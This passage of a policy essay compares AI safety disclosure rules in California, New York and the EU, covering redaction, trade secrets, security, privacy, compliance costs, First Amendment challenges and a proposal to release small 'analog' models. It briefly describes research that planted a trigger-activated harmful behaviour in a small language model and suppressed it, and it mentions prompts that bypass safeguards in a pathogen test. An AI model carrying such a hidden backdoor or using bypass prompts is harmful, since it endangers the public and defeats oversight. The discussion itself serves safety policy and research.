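New York's amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, has the same rule in nearly the same words. The version that Governor Hochul first signed required companies to make unredacted safety protocols available to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Companies also had to keep the unredacted copy for as long as the model was in use plus five years, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amendment removed both duties. New York's new office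 may still consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, and could perhaps ask for unredacted copies.

In either state, only the Attorney General can challenge a redaction in court. He or she would argue that the redaction was unnecessary and that the company had therefore failed to publish a compliant document. But neither law automatically gives the state the hidden text, so the Attorney General would probably have to subpoena it first. A reader who suspects a redaction hides a bad result can only complain, though a member of the company's safety staff who knows it does could use SB 53's whistleblower protections.

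Different rules apply to what companies send the state in confidence. Before California passes an incident report to another public body, it must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may consider those risks but doesn't have to. SB 53's redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, although the law firm Goodwin writes that companies may also redact their confidential summaries on internal use. Even without redacting, a company could leave a secret out of a summary, because the law doesn't say how detailed a summary must be.

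The EU puts the duty of secrecy mainly on the authorities that receive companies' information. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission and everyone else who helps apply the Act must protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. A company therefore can't refuse to hand over technical documentation just because it contains a trade secret. Anyone can ask the Commission for a copy of the documentation under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the person who asked can challenge a refusal in court.

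### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. AI developers spend heavily on finding out which data and training methods work. If a law makes them publish what they found, competitors can use it without that expense, and no court can make it secret again. xAI argues that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

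Few of the facts a safety regulator needs would help a competitor. Knowing that a company's model scored 34% on a biology test, or that the testers discarded 12 runs, doesn't help a competitor build a better model. A competitor could learn more from the mix of training data, the amount of computation, or the techniques testers used to get the model's best performance. A company can give these details to a regulator and keep them secret from competitors.

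Courts also expect a company to say what its secret is. When xAI challenged AB 2013, California's training-data law, Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims "generalized" and "abstract", as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had complied without apparent difficulty, but OpenAI's summary was too vague to show that publishing a detailed one would be harmless.

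xAI also claims that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep. xAI's position is strongest for older systems, since AB 2013 also covers models released before the law existed. The same precedent gives some protection to companies that report in confidence, because the state would risk having to pay if it broke its promise.

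Confidential reporting still carries some commercial risk. The few people who understand frontier models move between governments, evaluators and AI companies. An official who has read four developers' training methods will still remember them when working for a fifth. A regulator can reduce this risk by collecting only what it needs and limiting who reads it. California and New York already require their offices to restrict access to reports on internal use.

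### Security

A full report on the pathogen test would contain the questions, the model's best answers and the three prompts. Someone planning an attack could use all of it. This is the best reason for keeping part of a safety report secret, because the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision to publish.

But most of the facts that show whether the company kept its promise don't include the dangerous details. The score, the threshold and the number of attempts don't help anyone make a pathogen. The table shows what each audience could receive if a law sorted the material by risk.

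| Part of the test | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, threshold and the date the company set it | All | All | All |
| Attempts and discarded runs | Totals | List of runs, with reasons for discarding any | Complete logs |
| Questions and answers | Subjects covered and how biologists graded them | Samples, read in a secure room | All, on the company's computers |
| Prompts that bypass the safeguards | How many, once the company has fixed the fault | How many, how serious, and when the company fixed them | The prompts, to check that they no longer work |
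| Methods for getting the model to perform well | General description | Detailed description | Code and settings |
| Names of the biologists | Qualifications only | Names only if the regulator needs a witness | Names, for interviews |

Current laws give these audiences less, and the amount varies by place. In California, the public would get a summary of the test and its result, while the Office of Emergency Services might get nothing unless the test concerned internal use. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could ask for everything in the last column if the audit reasonably required it. The EU's AI Office would receive a detailed report with a few sample answers if the company had signed the Code of Practice.

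Security is also a better argument against confidential reporting than trade secrecy is. If 12 developers each sent a regulator four unredacted reports a year, the regulator would soon hold the world's most useful collection of AI weaknesses, and a single intrusion could expose them all. In the table, the auditor therefore reads the most dangerous material on the company's own computers. The regulator could rely on the auditor's signed findings and inspect the originals when something looked wrong.

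A company might cite public safety to hide an embarrassing result. SB 53 makes this a little harder because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form. A company that dismisses its model's answers as textbook material can't easily claim that publishing those answers would endanger people. It could reply that harmless facts become dangerous when someone puts them in the right order, which is sometimes true in biology. An outsider who has seen the full text, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report, can tell the public whether the redactions are reasonable.

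### Personal privacy

Test records, incident logs and staff surveys may contain personal information, such as a user's medical questions or the identity of an employee who criticized a manager. Skadden notes that the first version of the RAISE Act let developers redact personal information. The current texts in New York and California don't list privacy as a separate ground for redaction, but they allow redactions required by other laws, which would include many privacy laws.

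Companies can usually protect users' privacy by removing names or reporting totals. The public and the regulator can judge whether the safeguards worked without knowing who asked a chatbot for help with a pathogen. Removing names is less reliable when a conversation contains unusual details, such as a rare illness and a home town, so a company may have to withhold the whole text from the public.

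When a company reports confidentially, privacy affects how it shares records more than whether it shares them. The company can replace each name with a code and keep the key, which investigators would need to find the victim if a model injured someone. A company that deleted all personal details in the name of privacy would also delete evidence that the injured person might need in court.

### Cost to smaller developers

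Much of the cost of a report does not depend on the company's size. A basic outside audit at $300,000 would cost a company with $5 million in annual revenue 6% of that revenue, but a company with $500 million only 0.06%. If disclosure rules are expensive enough, they protect the largest developers from competition. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics of SB 53 said its requirements could be unduly burdensome and hold back innovation.

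The frontier laws already ease the burden on smaller developers considerably. In California and New York, a smaller frontier developer has to publish only seven basic items about a new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. New York also charges only large developers for the running costs of its new office. The objection that disclosure rules burden small developers applies more strongly to AB 2013, which has no size threshold, although small open-source teams completed the EU's longer training-data form before the biggest companies did.

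Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a company can afford. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

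Cost is a reason not to make a small company run new tests or write long documents, but it is a poor reason to let the company withhold existing records, since sending a finished test log to a regulator costs almost nothing. A law could therefore excuse small developers from publishing polished reports but still require them to keep their logs and hand them over on request.

### Compelled speech

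The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. A law that orders a company to publish information about its products compels speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that whether a court upholds such a law depends largely on which of three tests it applies.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
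|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it; few laws pass |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden; most laws pass |

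*Zauderer* (1985) was about a lawyer whose advertisement promised clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require such advertisements to mention those costs. Many courts have since applied the test to other disclosures, such as cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat comes from. Some judges would limit it to correcting misleading advertising. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the test to notices in pregnancy centres because abortion was a controversial subject. This encouraged companies to argue that other disclosures were controversial too.

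The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took up this argument in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court held that the reports weren't commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. It objected that the law made companies take positions on politically charged subjects chosen by the state, but suggested that a state could require them to disclose their existing moderation policies.

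Keeping a report confidential doesn't entirely remove the First Amendment problem. In another case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. The services would have given their assessments to the state in confidence, but the court still applied the First Amendment because the law made companies form and write down opinions about harmful content. A confidential report at least doesn't force a company to criticize its own product in front of customers, though.

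#### The climate ruling

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. The ruling may be the best available guide to how the court would treat AI safety disclosures. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*.

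The court applied strict scrutiny to two other requirements and found both probably unconstitutional. One made companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers, which the companies would often have to estimate. The other made them assess the financial risks of climate change, which required predictions as well as judgements on a contested political subject. The court thought California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

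The ruling is preliminary, and the judges split 2–1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the dissenting judge would have blocked even the reports on companies' own emissions, reasoning that facts don't become commercial speech just because investors find them useful. An AI company could make a similar argument about a pathogen test, since the people at risk from an engineered disease are mostly not its customers and the result may have little to do with any sale.

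#### xAI's challenge

xAI sued over AB 2013 as the law took effect. It wants strict scrutiny, while California defends the summaries as factual information about a product. On 4 March 2026 Judge Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. He didn't apply *Zauderer*, since the case was so far from misleading advertising, and used *Central Hudson* instead. It was too early, he decided, to tell whether the law demanded more than necessary, and he warned that xAI might still win as the case developed.

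The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November, so the law is still in force. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and mentioned the court's recent decisions on climate and drug-price disclosures. But one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so even a clear win for California wouldn't settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

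No court has yet considered a First Amendment challenge to a frontier safety law such as SB 53. If judges follow the climate ruling, the risk for each kind of disclosure is probably as follows.

| Disclosure | Likely exposure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, release date, training computation | Low | Facts about the company's own product |
| Test scores, number of attempts, discarded runs | Low | Past measurements, like a company's own emissions |
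| Safety framework | Moderate | A state can probably require existing policies, but SB 53 makes companies write one on ten set topics |
| What customers or other companies do with the model | High | Outside the company's own operations, like suppliers' emissions |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | High | A prediction about an uncertain and disputed danger |

SB 53 is most open to legal challenge where it requires companies to provide summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. California could argue that it asks only for the results of assessments that companies carry out under their own frameworks. A company could respond that the law requires it to write the framework and defines catastrophic risk.

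A legislature could reduce this exposure by asking for the 34% score, the 40% threshold and the test method instead of the company's opinion on whether its model could cause a disaster. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise asking for facts rather than judgements. Factual claims are also easier to disprove, so such a law would be easier to enforce. But the public would lose the company's explanation of what the score means, which readers without training in biology may need most.

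### Releasing a small copy of the model

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a way for outsiders to study a secret model without access to it. Within one to three months of releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to release a small "analog" that anyone could download, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The developer would train the analog on the same data as the original and then distil the original into it, which means teaching the analog to imitate it.

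Researchers at the AI company Martian estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000. That size suits an original with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. Even if staff costs doubled the figure, it would be about 0.2% of their estimate for training a frontier model.

The proposal depends on findings from small models carrying over to large ones. In one experiment, researchers hid a harmful behaviour, set off by a trigger, in a model with half a billion parameters. They found an adjustment to the model's internal calculations that suppressed the behaviour, then transferred it to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters that had the same kind of fault. The trigger had worked almost every time in these models, but after the transfer it worked less than 5% of the time. Another group transferred adjustments from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with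 8 billion.

These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones. Under the proposal, a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models. In the pathogen example, the analog might answer 4% of the questions correctly, and nobody could tell from this whether the original would score 20% or 60%.

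An analog also wouldn't show which tests the company ran, what it discarded, how well the original model's filters work, or what the company's agents do internally. It would arrive after the release it was meant to inform. It would create security and commercial risks, because users could remove its safety training, the company couldn't recall it, and competitors could probe it for clues about the training data.

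Analogs would be more useful as a supplement to reporting. Researchers who found a hidden tendency in the small model could publish a test for it, and a regulator could require the company to run that test on the large model and report the result confidentially.
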